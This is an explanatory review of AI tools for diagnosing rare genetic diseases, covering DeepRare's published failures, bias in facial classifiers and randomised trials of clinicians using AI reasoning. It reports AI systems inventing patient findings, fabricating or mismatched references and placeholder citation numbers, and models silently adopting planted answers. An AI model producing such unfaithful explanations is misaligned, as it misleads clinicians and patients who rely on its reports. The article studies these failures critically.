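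DeepRare's instructions also encourage one-sided explanations by telling the LLM to list five rare diseases and write three or four sentences on why each one fits the patient. Usually only one of the five can be right, so the LLM has to argue for at least four wrong disorders. It sometimes adds a point against a lower-ranked disorder, but in the five failures that Zhao and colleagues publish in full, the text for the top-ranked disorder never includes one.

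When two disorders look alike, a patient's features can strongly support the wrong one. One patient had 28 recorded features, including joined eyebrows, a small head, a short upturned nose and poor growth before birth. DeepRare cited these features and suggested Cornelia de Lange syndrome. The patient actually had a disorder caused by variants in the gene *CTCF*, which can produce a strikingly similar appearance, so checking the reasoning would not have exposed the mistake. According to the comment published with the case, DeepRare's answer was the most astute one possible from the features, and only molecular testing could have identified the right disorder.

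The usual accuracy scores can miss such confusions, so Guo and colleagues built GraphRareBench to reveal them. Each test case has two to four deliberately vague HPO terms and a pool of candidate disorders, typically 69, of which about five are close look-alikes of the correct one. When the LLM DeepSeek-V4-Flash placed the correct disorder among its first ten, it still ranked at least one look-alike higher 43.7% of the time. Two programs trained on the benchmark did so 29.3% and 22.1% of the time. The researchers generated the cases from disease descriptions, so the rates for real patients may differ.

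Guo and colleagues also compared two agents that could look up evidence before ranking the candidates. The agents were about equally accurate, but one covered 56 percentage points more of the evidence on the correct disorder than the other. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that an agent examined the facts that support it.

### What the experts agreed with

The abstract of the DeepRare paper reports 95.4% expert agreement on the system's reasoning chains and says this confirms their validity. The figure comes from a narrower review, in which ten physicians examined 180 cases, three to each case. They saw the patient's information, DeepRare's diagnoses and its references, and judged whether each reference was reliable and directly relevant to the diagnosis DeepRare had given. On average, 95.4% of the references in a case passed.

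References can pass this test even when the diagnosis is wrong, because a good paper about Cornelia de Lange syndrome is reliable and relevant to that diagnosis whether or not the patient has the syndrome. DeepRare's first choice was correct in about 57% of cases across its main tests. If it did equally well on these 180 cases, about 77 of its first choices were wrong. Even if every rejected reference came from those 77 cases, about 89% of their references would still have passed.

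The physicians did not have to judge whether the patient's features favoured the diagnosis over the alternatives, or whether the references had influenced the ranking. The 95.4% is therefore a score for DeepRare's sources. It is useful because it suggests that a clinician who follows a link will usually find something worth reading.

Some of the rejected references did not exist. When DeepRare had no real link to an article, it sometimes produced a plausible web address that led nowhere, although its last step is meant to remove dead links. Other references were about the wrong disease because the diagnosis was wrong.

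The published failures also contain faults that a score for references could miss. In one, an infant had died with very high blood ammonia, and DeepRare suggested ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency. Its explanation cited similar cases in support, but the reference was to a patient with a different disease, propionic acidemia. The text cited sources numbered up to 15, but the reference list stopped at 11. In the *CTCF* case, 5 of the 15 references DeepRare cited as evidence for its diagnosis were only suggestions from an LLM.

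The references in the hypophosphatasia case were worse. They were a declaration on population policy, two papers on head and neck cancer, and one on the psychological effects of castration and oestrogen therapy. Notes beside them described them as irrelevant. Their PubMed numbers included 12345678 and 23456789, so the numbers were probably placeholders that happened to match real papers. Each failure received only one label, and Zhao and colleagues use this case to illustrate poor weighing of features, so the 2.5% for misused sources may understate how often wrong explanations had bad references.

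### One patient, two disorders

Geneticists usually look for one disorder that explains all of a patient's features, and most of the time they are right to. Gimeno, Tinker and colleagues examined the records of 2,799 people evaluated by the US Undiagnosed Diseases Network (*Prevalence of Individuals With Multiple Diagnosed Genetic Diseases*, 2024). Of the 766 with a diagnosis, 35 (4.6%) had more than one, and 32 (4.2%) had at least two genetic disorders.

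Figures are similar in other groups of patients. Malhotra, Thorpe and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple molecular diagnoses identified through genome sequencing*, found that 3.7% of 872 diagnosed patients had two or more disorders related to the symptoms that prompted the test. In a German programme, about 2% of 499 solved cases did, according to *Next-generation phenotyping integrated in a national framework for patients with ultrarare disorders*. *Methods to Improve Molecular Diagnosis in Genomic Cold Cases in Pediatric Neurology* cites 4.9% among the diagnosed members of a group of 7,374. All these figures exclude undetected second disorders.

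A calculation that considers one disorder at a time can strongly favor the wrong diagnosis when a patient has two disorders. Suppose a child has disorders A and B, and each causes a different three of the child's six features. Each feature that A causes multiplies the odds of A by 20, and each feature it doesn't cause multiplies them by 0.1. Together, the six features multiply the odds of A by 8, and the same is true for B. A third disorder, C, is loosely associated with all six features. Each one multiplies the odds of C by 3, so together they multiply them by 729.

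If all three disorders were equally common, C would be favoured over A by about 90 to 1, even though the child doesn't have C. C would also have the tidiest explanation, with six features in favour and none against. The display for A would show three strong bars in favour and three against. This pattern is the clue that the child has two disorders, but it looks like a poor match.

One of Malhotra and colleagues' patients had a heart defect, widely spaced and down-slanting eyes, a webbed neck, a sunken chest and anaemia. The patient had both Jacobsen syndrome, caused by a deletion on chromosome 11, and a form of sickle cell disease, caused by variants in a haemoglobin gene. An LLM could write a fluent case for Noonan syndrome from the first four findings and call the anaemia incidental.

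Human experts make the same kind of mistake. When a patient's features don't fit a known pattern, geneticists usually suspect a new disorder or an unusually broad form of a known one, according to *Challenging Occam's Razor*. *Phenotypic expansion illuminates multilocus pathogenic variation* reports a reanalysis of exome data from 19 families with an apparently broad form of a disorder. Harmful variants at more than one place in the genome were involved in 6 of these families, compared with 2 of 87 other families.

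A catalogue can list a combination of disorders as a single disease. Doctors described Fitzsimmons syndrome in four unrelated families, and it received its own number in OMIM. Its features were intellectual disability, stiff and weak legs, short stature and unusually shaped growing ends of the bones. *Genome sequencing and implications for rare disorders* reports that twins with this diagnosis had two separate disorders, one caused by a variant in *TRPS1* and the other by variants in *SACS*. In a third, unrelated person, a variant in another gene explained some of the features. Before these discoveries, a program could have matched the twins to Fitzsimmons syndrome perfectly, with a faithful chain and an accurate citation.

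### Disorders that are new or easy to miss

Sometimes a patient's disorder has not been named yet. Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers discover about 260 to 280 rare genetic diseases a year. DeepRare would still give a patient with an undiscovered disease a list of five disorders with reasons for each, but none of them could be correct. Of the 2,799 people in Gimeno and colleagues' study, 2,033 still had no diagnosis after the network's experts had evaluated them. Some presumably have known disorders that nobody recognised, but others may have disorders that have not been named.

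Known disorders are easy to miss when they are mild or when the examiner has little experience of them. *DiGeorge Syndrome Diagnosed at Age 38* describes a patient whose 22q11.2 deletion went unrecognised well into adulthood. It also cites a study of 156 Chinese adults with heart defects such as tetralogy of Fallot, 11.5% of whom had the deletion without knowing it. A clinical geneticist saw unusual facial features in all of those with the deletion, while a cardiologist saw them in only two thirds, although both were looking for signs of it.

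If the cardiologist had entered the features into a diagnostic tool, the facial features would often have been missing. The tool could then have faithfully explained why another disorder fitted better, and the cardiologist would have found nothing to dispute.

### Features described mainly in people of European ancestry

A facial feature that suggests a disorder in one population can be ordinary in another. Upward-slanting eyes, for example, are common in healthy people of Asian ancestry. Tools learn what is typical from published descriptions and photographs, mostly of people of European ancestry.

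*GestaltMatcher Database* (Lesmann, Hustinx and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of 10,980 photographs of 8,346 patients with 581 disorders, assembled partly to correct an imbalance in patients' ancestry. Even so, 67% of the patients were of European ancestry, 19% Asian and 7% African. The researchers used the photographs to train and test GestaltMatcher, a program that converts each face to numbers and looks for patients with similar faces.

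GestaltMatcher was 17 percentage points more accurate for European patients than for African patients on the six disorders that appeared in both groups. Across all the photographs, it ranked the correct disorder first more often for African patients (62%, compared with 55% for European patients), but the European photographs covered many more disorders, including extremely rare ones that are hard to recognise.

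More varied training data improved average accuracy. Lesmann and colleagues enlarged a European training set with either more Europeans or an equal number of people from elsewhere. Averaged across ancestry groups, first-choice accuracy was 50% with the all-European set and 67% with the mixed set, though accuracy for Europeans was about 4 points lower with the mixed set. An earlier study by Lumaka Zola and colleagues found a similar effect in Face2Gene, the app that uses DeepGestalt. The app initially recognised Down syndrome in 80% of white patients but only 36.8% of African patients. After the researchers trained it on African faces, it recognised 94.7% of the African patients.

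A displayed chain doesn't reveal that the data are unrepresentative, because the chain draws on the same data. Suppose a facial feature occurs in 80% of Europeans with a disorder, 40% of Africans with it, and 10% of people without it in either group (these numbers are invented). When the feature is absent, a program that uses the European rate multiplies the odds of the disorder by 0.22. For an African patient, the correct multiplier is 0.67. If the odds were even before, the program lowers the probability to 18% when it should be 40%. The explanation that the patient "lacks the typical face" would accurately describe the program's reasoning and agree with the literature, but that literature describes the typical face of European patients.

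A clinician could catch the error if the tool showed which population its frequencies came from. That would help more here than another sentence about the patient's features.

### Answers other than a single name

Many of DeepRare's failures were look-alike cases. In these 77 cases, DeepRare identified the right clinical category but picked the wrong disorder within it. They would not have counted as failures if DeepRare had been allowed to name only the category and the specialists had accepted that as an answer.

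DeepRare suggested OTC deficiency for the infant with high ammonia, who actually had CPS1 deficiency. Both disorders interrupt the urea cycle, which the liver uses to dispose of ammonia. According to the comment on the case, a urinary orotic acid test often distinguishes them, but the input contained no such result. An answer such as "a urea cycle disorder, probably OTC or CPS1 deficiency; measure urinary orotic acid" would have been correct and given the clinician a next step. The distinction also matters to the parents because the two disorders are inherited differently.

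A category is useful only if it narrows the options. "A genetic disorder of development" would almost always be correct but too broad to help, so the answer should also name the test or examination that distinguishes the disorders within the category.

A tool should also be able to suggest that a person has no rare disorder, and some do this poorly. *Validation of 3 Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping Tools (DeepGestalt, GestaltMatcher, and D-Score)* compared 4,796 photographs of patients with 323 of people whose faces showed no sign of a syndrome. DeepGestalt usually scored patients higher, but its AUROC was only 0.73, which means an unaffected face would score higher than a patient's about a quarter of the time.

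Zhao and colleagues added a screening step to DeepRare and tested it on 1,227 people with a rare disease and 4,825 who were healthy or had a common one. DeepSeek-V3, DeepRare's central LLM, wrongly classed about 63% of the people without a rare disease as having one when it worked alone. With the screening step, DeepRare did so for about 4%, but it missed about 14% of the people who had a rare disease.

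DeepRare's main instructions don't give the LLM that option, so its output can look odd. Given four eye findings and exome data, DeepRare correctly ranked an inherited disease of the optic nerve first. It also listed a blood disorder fourth, with a note that the patient's features didn't match it.

For a disorder without a name, a tool can instead point to similar patients. *Biallelic variants in the noncoding RNA gene RNU4-2* describes a newly recognised syndrome in people with variants in both copies of that gene. The researchers used GestaltMatcher to measure how closely 11 of these people resembled 90 people with ReNU syndrome, which is linked to the same gene. They had excluded ReNU syndrome from the program's training, so the comparison did not depend on training the program to name either disorder. In a clinic, a match between two undiagnosed patients could prompt a search for variants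 in the same gene.

### Findings and diseases that do not exist

An explanation can also cite features that nobody recorded. In one of its published failures, DeepRare suggested CREST syndrome, a form of the connective tissue disease scleroderma, for a patient with focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a scarring of the kidney's filters. Its supporting findings included telangiectasia (small widened blood vessels in the skin) and Raynaud phenomenon, in which the fingers turn white in the cold. Both are typical of CREST syndrome, but neither was among the 20 features in the input.

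The *CTCF* case contains a subtler example. The patient had an unusually small cornea, but DeepRare's argument for CHARGE syndrome listed "coloboma/microcornea". A coloboma, a gap in one of the structures of the eye, is a much stronger clue to CHARGE syndrome than a small cornea.

Models that interpret images can also invent findings, as in the experiment where they described abnormalities on chest X-rays they had never received. A displayed chain is best at exposing this kind of error. A clinician who has met the patient can see at once that nobody has mentioned white fingers. A specialist who reviews only the written explanation, perhaps in another hospital, would have to compare it with the patient's original notes.

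A disease can also be fictitious. In early 2024, the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team at the University of Gothenburg published two blog posts and two preprints about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had made up to see whether LLMs would repeat it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise in the preprints and stated in at least one that the whole paper was invented.

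By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as a relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini was attributing it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might be bixonimania. Some people had asked about bixonimania by name, but others had asked only about discoloured eyelids. Some scientists also cited the preprints, apparently without reading them. The server has since removed both preprints.

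Newer chatbots may well recognise this hoax, which is now famous, but similar fakes could still mislead a diagnostic tool that searches the web. A link to one of the preprints would have worked and been relevant to the diagnosis, so only someone who read the paper would have found the problem. False references are also spreading through the literature that such tools search. Nature's news team, working with the company Grounded AI, estimated that at least tens of thousands of publications from 2025 contain invalid references generated by AI.

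DeepRare has some protection against invented diseases because it converts the names of its candidates to Orphanet or OMIM entries. But the same step would have accepted Fitzsimmons syndrome while it was still in the catalogue.

### What happens after the wrong name

Zhao and colleagues tested DeepRare on patients who already had a diagnosis, so its mistakes harmed nobody. In a clinic, DeepRare's argument for Sjögren syndrome would probably have led to more antibody tests and perhaps a lip biopsy, none of which would have found hypophosphatasia. The wrong diagnosis could also have affected treatment. The patient had osteoporosis, which doctors often treat with bisphosphonates. Doctors generally avoid these drugs in hypophosphatasia because they may make the bone disease worse.

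Naming the wrong disorder can also make a genetic test less informative. DeepRare's text on Cornelia de Lange syndrome mentioned the genes *NIPBL* and *SMC1A*. If a clinician had ordered tests of only those genes, they would have missed the harmful variant, which was in *CTCF*. Geneticists sometimes diagnose Cornelia de Lange syndrome from its features alone, so a clinician persuaded by the explanation might have kept the diagnosis despite the negative result. Exome sequencing would have been safer because it also covers *CTCF*.

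DNA evidence can make a wrong chain more persuasive. One patient had delayed development, delayed speech and a small head, which many disorders share. DeepRare put Kleefstra syndrome 2 at the top of its list, citing a variant that cuts short the protein made from the gene *KMT2C* and a close match between the features and the gene. The patient actually had Coffin-Siris syndrome 4, which DeepRare ranked third based on a variant of uncertain significance. A clinician who stopped at the first entry would have missed the correct diagnosis and a suggestion, further down, to check whether the patient's little fingers were short or missing, a typical sign of Coffin-Siris syndrome.

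Stopping early matters because the answer is often already in the patient's data. In Gimeno and colleagues' study, 20 of the 35 people with more than one diagnosis had undergone exome sequencing before they joined the network. The original analysis had found a variant behind the final diagnosis in only 2 of them. The network found such variants in 19 when it reanalysed the exomes, which nobody would have done if a plausible diagnosis had closed the case.

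Gimeno and colleagues warn that assuming a single disease may delay diagnosis, but their figures don't show a delay. People with two diagnoses had waited 10.0 years on average, compared with 10.7 for people with one. But only 27 people with two diagnoses had usable dates, and the comparison leaves out anyone whose second disorder is still unrecognised.

The wrong diagnosis can also stay in the patient's record after the consultation. Suppose a clinician pastes DeepRare's paragraph on Sjögren syndrome into the patient's notes as a possibility. The next doctor's letter shortens it to "probable Sjögren syndrome", and a clerk adds the diagnostic code. A year later, another hospital gives the whole record to an LLM, which names Sjögren syndrome and writes new reasons for it.

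This sequence is hypothetical, but its last step is realistic because the models in the hint tests often adopted a planted answer without mentioning it. The doctor at the second hospital would see two explanations that agreed, with no sign that the second depended on the first. Labelling the original paragraph as unverified AI output would help, but only if the label was copied with the paragraph each time.

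## Does seeing the reasoning help clinicians diagnose genetic and rare diseases?

DeepRare's written arguments for the wrong disorders are persuasive, but no clinician had to act on them. Only one small published study in genetics appears to have compared clinicians who saw an AI's reasons with clinicians who saw only its answers. Two larger studies gave clinicians an AI that writes out its reasons, but neither included a group that saw only the answers.

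### Geneticists with and without saliency maps

Sümer and colleagues compared how medical geneticists used their face classifier with and without an explanation of its output. They invited 124 geneticists and analysed the answers of 31. Each geneticist looked at photographs of 18 children, chose a diagnosis for each child and rated their own confidence. They then saw each photograph again with the classifier's output and answered a second time. Eighteen of the geneticists, randomly assigned, saw only the probability of each diagnosis. The other 13 also saw a saliency map and scores for the eyes, nose and mouth.

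The researchers chose three photographs for each of the classifier's five syndromes, and three of unaffected children, so that the classifier was right about two of every three.

| Change after seeing the classifier's output | Predictions only | Predictions and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the classifier was right (12 photographs) | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Accuracy when it was wrong (6 photographs) | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
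| Accuracy overall | +5.6 points | +3.1 points |
| Confidence when the classifier was right | +0.296 | +0.409 |
| Confidence when it was wrong | −0.056 | −0.154 |

With predictions alone, the average geneticist gained about 2.3 correct answers where the classifier was right and lost about 1.3 where it was wrong. With the maps, the average gain was about 1.8 and the average loss about 1.2. The maps therefore did not noticeably protect geneticists from the classifier's mistakes.

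The study was too small to rule out such protection. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, ranges from the maps preventing nine tenths of the harm done by wrong predictions to the maps almost doubling it. Some of the change may also have come from looking at each face twice. The study can't separate this effect from the classifier's, because nobody took a second look without the classifier, but it would have affected both groups alike.

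The classifier's high error rate gave the researchers enough mistakes to study, but it makes the classifier look less useful than a better one would be. If it had been right 90% of the time and the geneticists had reacted the same way, accuracy would have risen by about 15 points with predictions alone and 11 with maps. They might have reacted differently, though, to a tool that was rarely wrong.

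The classifier helped least with faces that had subtle features. Two clinicians had sorted the photographs into nine with obvious features and nine with subtle ones. On the obvious faces, accuracy rose by about 14 percentage points both with and without the maps. On the subtle ones, it fell by 2 points without the maps and by 8 with them.

### Doubt that did not change the diagnosis

Confidence is the only measure on which the maps may have helped. Geneticists who saw them gained more confidence when the classifier was right and lost more when it was wrong, which is what appropriate reliance requires. The differences were small on a scale from −2 to +2 and could be due to chance.

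The extra doubt did not lead to better answers, perhaps because the survey required even unconvinced participants to give a diagnosis. In a clinic, a doubtful geneticist could examine the child again or order a test that covers several syndromes, so doubt might be more useful there than in the experiment.

One child in the study had Kabuki syndrome, a rare disorder that affects growth, learning and the face. The classifier gave 22q11.2 deletion syndrome a probability of 89.5%, and the map highlighted the child's eyebrows. People with Kabuki syndrome often have distinctive eyebrows, so the highlighted area was a clue to the correct diagnosis, but only for geneticists who already knew about this feature. A specialist on the research team suspected that many didn't know about it, and that the highlighting may have distracted them. Accuracy on this photograph fell more in the group with maps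 than in the group without them, although the group with maps was less confident in the wrong answer.

A map of a child with Noonan syndrome worked better. The classifier's answer was correct, and the map emphasised the eyes, whose downward slant is a classic sign of the syndrome. Geneticists who saw this map improved more than those who did not.

Most participants still disliked the maps. On a usefulness scale from −2 to +2, the predictions averaged 0.66 and 0.54 in the two groups, while the maps averaged −0.44 and the region scores −0.55. Of the 11 people in the map group who left comments, 7 called the tools unhelpful, and 2 said they did not know how to use them, despite a tutorial. How useful people found the predictions had almost no relation to whether their answers improved, and for the maps the relation was weak.

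Sümer and colleagues suggest that software should name features instead of marking regions. Their scores covered three parts of the face, but the team had previously linked about 50 features to these syndromes. The suggestion is sensible, but this study did not test it, and the study appears to have been published only as a preprint. Naming features also requires software that can detect them reliably, which is difficult, as FaceMesh2HPO's uneven results show.

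### Physicians using RaDaR

AI made a much larger difference to physicians who were not geneticists. Chen and colleagues tested RaDaR, their LLM that reasons from a doctor's notes, in a randomised trial in early 2026. They recruited 84 physicians in paediatrics, neurology or internal medicine from 28 hospitals, and 76 completed the trial. Half of those 76 had been in practice for four years or less.

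Each physician received five real cases from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, with each record cut off before it named the diagnosis or reported a decisive test. The physicians first gave a diagnosis unaided, then tried again with help. One group could search the internet but was told not to use any LLM, while the other could use both the internet and RaDaR.

Unaided, the physicians diagnosed about one case in eight correctly. Accuracy then rose to 28.0% in the search group and 49.4% in the RaDaR group, a difference of 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11 to 32). Both groups took just under four minutes per case. Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. They accepted closely related diagnoses as well as exact ones, so 49.4% overstates how often physicians named the precise disorder.

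Dropouts cannot explain the result. The RaDaR group ended with 36 physicians and the search group with 40. If each group had started with 42, and the six missing from the RaDaR group had got every case wrong, that group's average would still have been about 42%.

This is good evidence that RaDaR helps, but not that its reasoning does. The physicians could use RaDaR freely, and Chen and colleagues do not specify which parts of its output appeared on the screen or which the physicians read. Physicians cannot diagnose a disorder they have never heard of, so seeing its name may have been enough to lead them to the right web page. A third group that saw only RaDaR's list of names would have shown how much the reasoning added. The trial also does not show whether RaDaR is better than a general chatbot, because the search group could not use one.

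Some patients probably need more than the name of a disorder. Chen and colleagues also ran RaDaR on the past records of 113 patients, visit by visit. In 61% of them, it listed the correct disorder before the doctors had recorded any suspicion of it, and the average lead across the whole group was just under two months. The doctors never saw these suggestions, so the lead is only potential.

One of the 113 patients had lived with fatty overgrowth on the left side of the body for 16 years, and exome sequencing of a blood sample had found nothing. RaDaR suggested PIK3CA-related overgrowth spectrum at the first visit, and genetic testing of a soft-tissue biopsy supported the diagnosis several months later. The variants that cause this condition usually arise after conception and may be present only in the affected tissue, so a blood test can miss them. A doctor given only the condition's name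 might have rejected it because of the negative exome. With an explanation of why the blood test could be wrong, the doctor would have known which sample to send.

### Fewer mistakes, held more firmly

Physicians in the RaDaR group were wrong less often but much surer of their mistakes. They reported high confidence, meaning 4 or 5 out of 5, in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1% in the search group. The published percentages imply these counts:

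| Outcome | Search only (200 diagnoses) | Search and RaDaR (180 diagnoses) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 56 (28.0%) | 89 (49.4%) |
| Wrong, without high confidence | 105 (52.5%) | 31 (17.2%) |
| Wrong, with high confidence | 39 (19.5%) | 60 (33.3%) |

Confident mistakes rose from a fifth of all cases to a third, even though total mistakes fell. A doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis may stop looking, whereas one who doubts it may refer the patient or keep investigating. The trial did not follow what doctors did after a wrong answer, and whether RaDaR would help patients as much as its accuracy suggests depends on that.

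Chen and colleagues also compared physicians' confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, with whether they were correct, scored as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The average gap between the two was 0.48 with RaDaR and 0.39 with search alone. A physician who chose the middle of the scale every time would have a gap of 0.50, so confidence was a very poor guide to correctness in the RaDaR group.

RaDaR's fluent reasoning is an obvious possible cause, but a bare list of names from a computer might have had the same effect. The geneticists in the face experiment, by contrast, lost a little confidence when the classifier was wrong. As specialists, they could compare its answer with the face and their own experience. Most of the physicians in the RaDaR trial knew too little about the disorders to do this. Spichak (2026), in *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases*, quotes a similar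 concern from Aranzazu Viñas of the University of the Basque Country. Viñas points out that people learn less well from poor and uncertain evidence, so AI's errors may be harder to detect in rare diseases.

The physicians may also have passed over correct suggestions. RaDaR's first five suggestions include the correct diagnosis for about 67% of Peking Union's records in general. If it did equally well on the trial cases, physicians who scored 49.4% must have missed some diagnoses that RaDaR had suggested. However, the trial cases may have been harder, and the two tests used different marking rules.

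### Reopening old cases at Boston Children's Hospital

Written reasons may be more valuable to specialists who have the time and knowledge to check them. Specialists checked a model's reasons in a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2026. Researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI used OpenAI's o3 Deep Research model to re-examine 376 cases that earlier analysis had failed to solve.

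In OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026), a model received each patient's HPO terms, a filtered table of variants and, usually, genetic data from both parents. It had to explain how the features, inheritance pattern, variant and published literature fitted together. At least two team members reviewed each candidate. They counted a diagnosis only if they had classified the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a certified laboratory had confirmed it, and the clinical team had given the family the result.

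The team reached 18 diagnoses, or 4.8% of the cases. It diagnosed 10 of 100 children with neurodevelopmental conditions but only 2 of 200 cases of sudden unexpected death. Eleven of the 18 diagnoses were new. The other seven patients had already received the same diagnosis elsewhere, but it was missing from the records the team used, which makes those cases a useful check on the method.

The researchers did not measure how much work the false leads caused, how long the experts spent or what the review cost. Alan Beggs, who directs the hospital's centre for rare-disease research, said at an event recorded in OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026) that the model usually suggests roughly two to six genetic changes per case, and perhaps none of them is right. At that rate, 376 cases would produce about 750 to 2,250 candidates, or roughly 40 to 125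 for every diagnosis. If two reviewers each spent 15 minutes on every candidate (an invented figure), each diagnosis would take about 20 to 60 hours of expert time.

The older method is slow as well. Catherine Brownstein, another co-author of the study, said an analyst can spend several hours on a variant before realising it cannot be the cause. The AI helped specialists sift the information in about six to 10 minutes per case, according to ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026). The approach may save time even with many false leads, but confirming this would require comparing it with ordinary reanalysis.

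In at least one case, a model's explanation changed an expert's mind. A patient had vitiligo, which causes pale patches of skin, along with a heart malformation and high blood pressure in the lungs. The model identified a variant in the gene *S1PR1* as a possible cause, and Brownstein did not believe it at first. But the model also proposed a possible mechanism based on several papers, including one from about 2000 that suggested the gene was involved in vitiligo, and Brownstein decided to investigate. Without the explanation, Brownstein would probably not have pursued the gene. The link still needs laboratory evidence, so it is too early to know whether the explanation pointed to a real cause or made a wrong one seem plausible.

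Another explanation led to a diagnosis. A young person with early psychosis also had heart, immune and developmental problems. The model connected these with a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 and proposed a 22q11.2 deletion, although the table of variants did not list one. Genome sequencing confirmed the deletion. A geneticist could have ordered a test for the deletion from the disorder's name alone, but the poor-quality readings were a reason to look for it first.

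Testing the model also exposed a mistake by the experts. While developing the method, the team tried it on 20 solved cases, and it seemed to get one wrong. When they looked again, they found the patient had two genetic conditions, and they had recognised only one.

These cases show how reasons can help, but not how many of the 18 diagnoses depended on them, because every reviewer in the study had the reasons. The reviewers also knew the model's confidence score for each answer, which may have directed their attention as much as the reasons did. In the solved cases used for testing, that score averaged 85.6 when the model was consistently right and 42.1 when its answer was wrong or unknown.

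Better data may also explain some of the success. Public databases already listed several of the variants as harmful, so a conventional program with up-to-date information might have found them. At the recorded event, an audience member asked how much of the gain came from reasoning and how much from exposure to the right data. Suyash Shringarpure of OpenAI said combining the data was definitely important, but did not recall whether the team had tested other models.

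### What genetics professionals say they want

Clinicians' opinions are easier to collect than evidence of benefit. *Artificial intelligence in clinical genetics* (Berkstresser, Ledgister Hanchard and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 215 American genetics clinicians and trainees between October 2023 and June 2024. Of these, 83% felt they knew too little about AI, 98% wanted more education about it, and 82% wanted further regulation before using it in their practice. Genetic counsellors were more likely than geneticists to agree that AI gives reliable outputs (85% compared with 52%) and to want further regulation (97.5% compared with 68%).

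These answers do not show whether the respondents want reasons with each diagnosis. Some did not realise they were using AI. At first, 52% of the clinicians said they never used it in the clinic, but only 24% said so after a short tutorial on current applications, including facial analysis and genomic testing.

Daley, Griswold and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Chatbots in Genetic Counseling Practice*, surveyed 217 genetic counsellors and students in North America. About 77% had used general chatbots outside clinical settings, but only 9% used or recommended chatbots designed for clinical genetics. Many counsellors' views of AI explanations may therefore be based on general chatbots.

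Interviews give a better idea of what clinicians mean when they ask for transparency. Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2025), in *Workflow analysis and evaluation of a next-generation phenotyping tool*, interviewed 15 German geneticists about AI and the Face2Gene app. Nine said that transparency would encourage them to accept an AI tool, and eight named excessive trust as a risk. One wanted to know "how something works when I upload patient data there", and another who finances the company behind a tool. Six cared about a tool's training data. A good manual could provide all of this information without explaining any individual patient's result.

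Twelve of the 15 clinicians reported good experiences with Face2Gene, although it does not name the features behind its ranking. One of them called it a good decision aid but would never make a diagnosis from it without molecular evidence. Some thought its usefulness depended on the user's experience, and one considered it most helpful at the start of a career. Twelve also said that time pressure affected whether they used the app, so a longer explanation might go unread.

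## What do trials in other specialties show?

No group in the RaDaR trial saw the AI's answer without its reasoning, but an experiment with radiologists included a group that saw little more than the answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of almost 14 years' medical experience for *The effect of medical explanations from large language models*. Each diagnosed the same 20 published cases from a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, typing in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

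### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. Three groups saw advice from an early 2024 version of GPT-4, with its mistakes uncorrected.

| What the radiologists saw | Radiologists | AI's first answer correct | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – |
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
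| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 30 | 65% | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

The answers differed by format in the case of a 59-year-old woman who had a painful right eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket, and many masses in the liver. The diagnosis was uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. The brief answer suggested a cancer that had spread from the eye, possibly a melanoma. The step-by-step answer named melanoma and went through the symptoms, the scans and the history of blindness. The list of five put metastatic carcinoma first and did not include melanoma.

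Step-by-step reasoning beat the brief answer by 7.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and the list by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3). This is the best evidence so far that showing an AI's reasoning helps doctors. The participants were specialists working in their own field, and they were randomly assigned to a format.

However, the groups also differed in how accurate the AI's answers were. GPT-4 produced each format from a separate prompt, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step, compared with 15 when it answered briefly. One extra correct answer in 20 would raise the accuracy of a radiologist who followed it by up to 5 percentage points, so it could account for most of the 7.2-point difference.

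Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the brief answer. They also analyzed only the cases where the AI had been equally right or equally wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the brief answer, and the reasoning had no significant effect. Judging by the published percentages, only eight cases seem to have qualified, and accuracy was so high that the AI was probably right in all of them. The second check therefore provides almost no evidence about how radiologists handle wrong advice.

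### When the radiologists followed wrong advice

Spitzer and colleagues believe the reasoning helped radiologists spot the AI's errors. They counted how often a radiologist's diagnosis matched the AI's and separated cases by whether the AI's diagnosis and its explanation were correct.

| AI's diagnosis | AI's explanation | Matched a brief answer | Matched the first item on a list | Matched a step-by-step answer |
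|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Correct | Incorrect | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Incorrect | Correct | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The figures support that account when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the brief answer. Seeing the steps did not make radiologists better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning accepted 30.4% of wrong diagnoses, while those who saw a brief answer accepted 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on the explanation.

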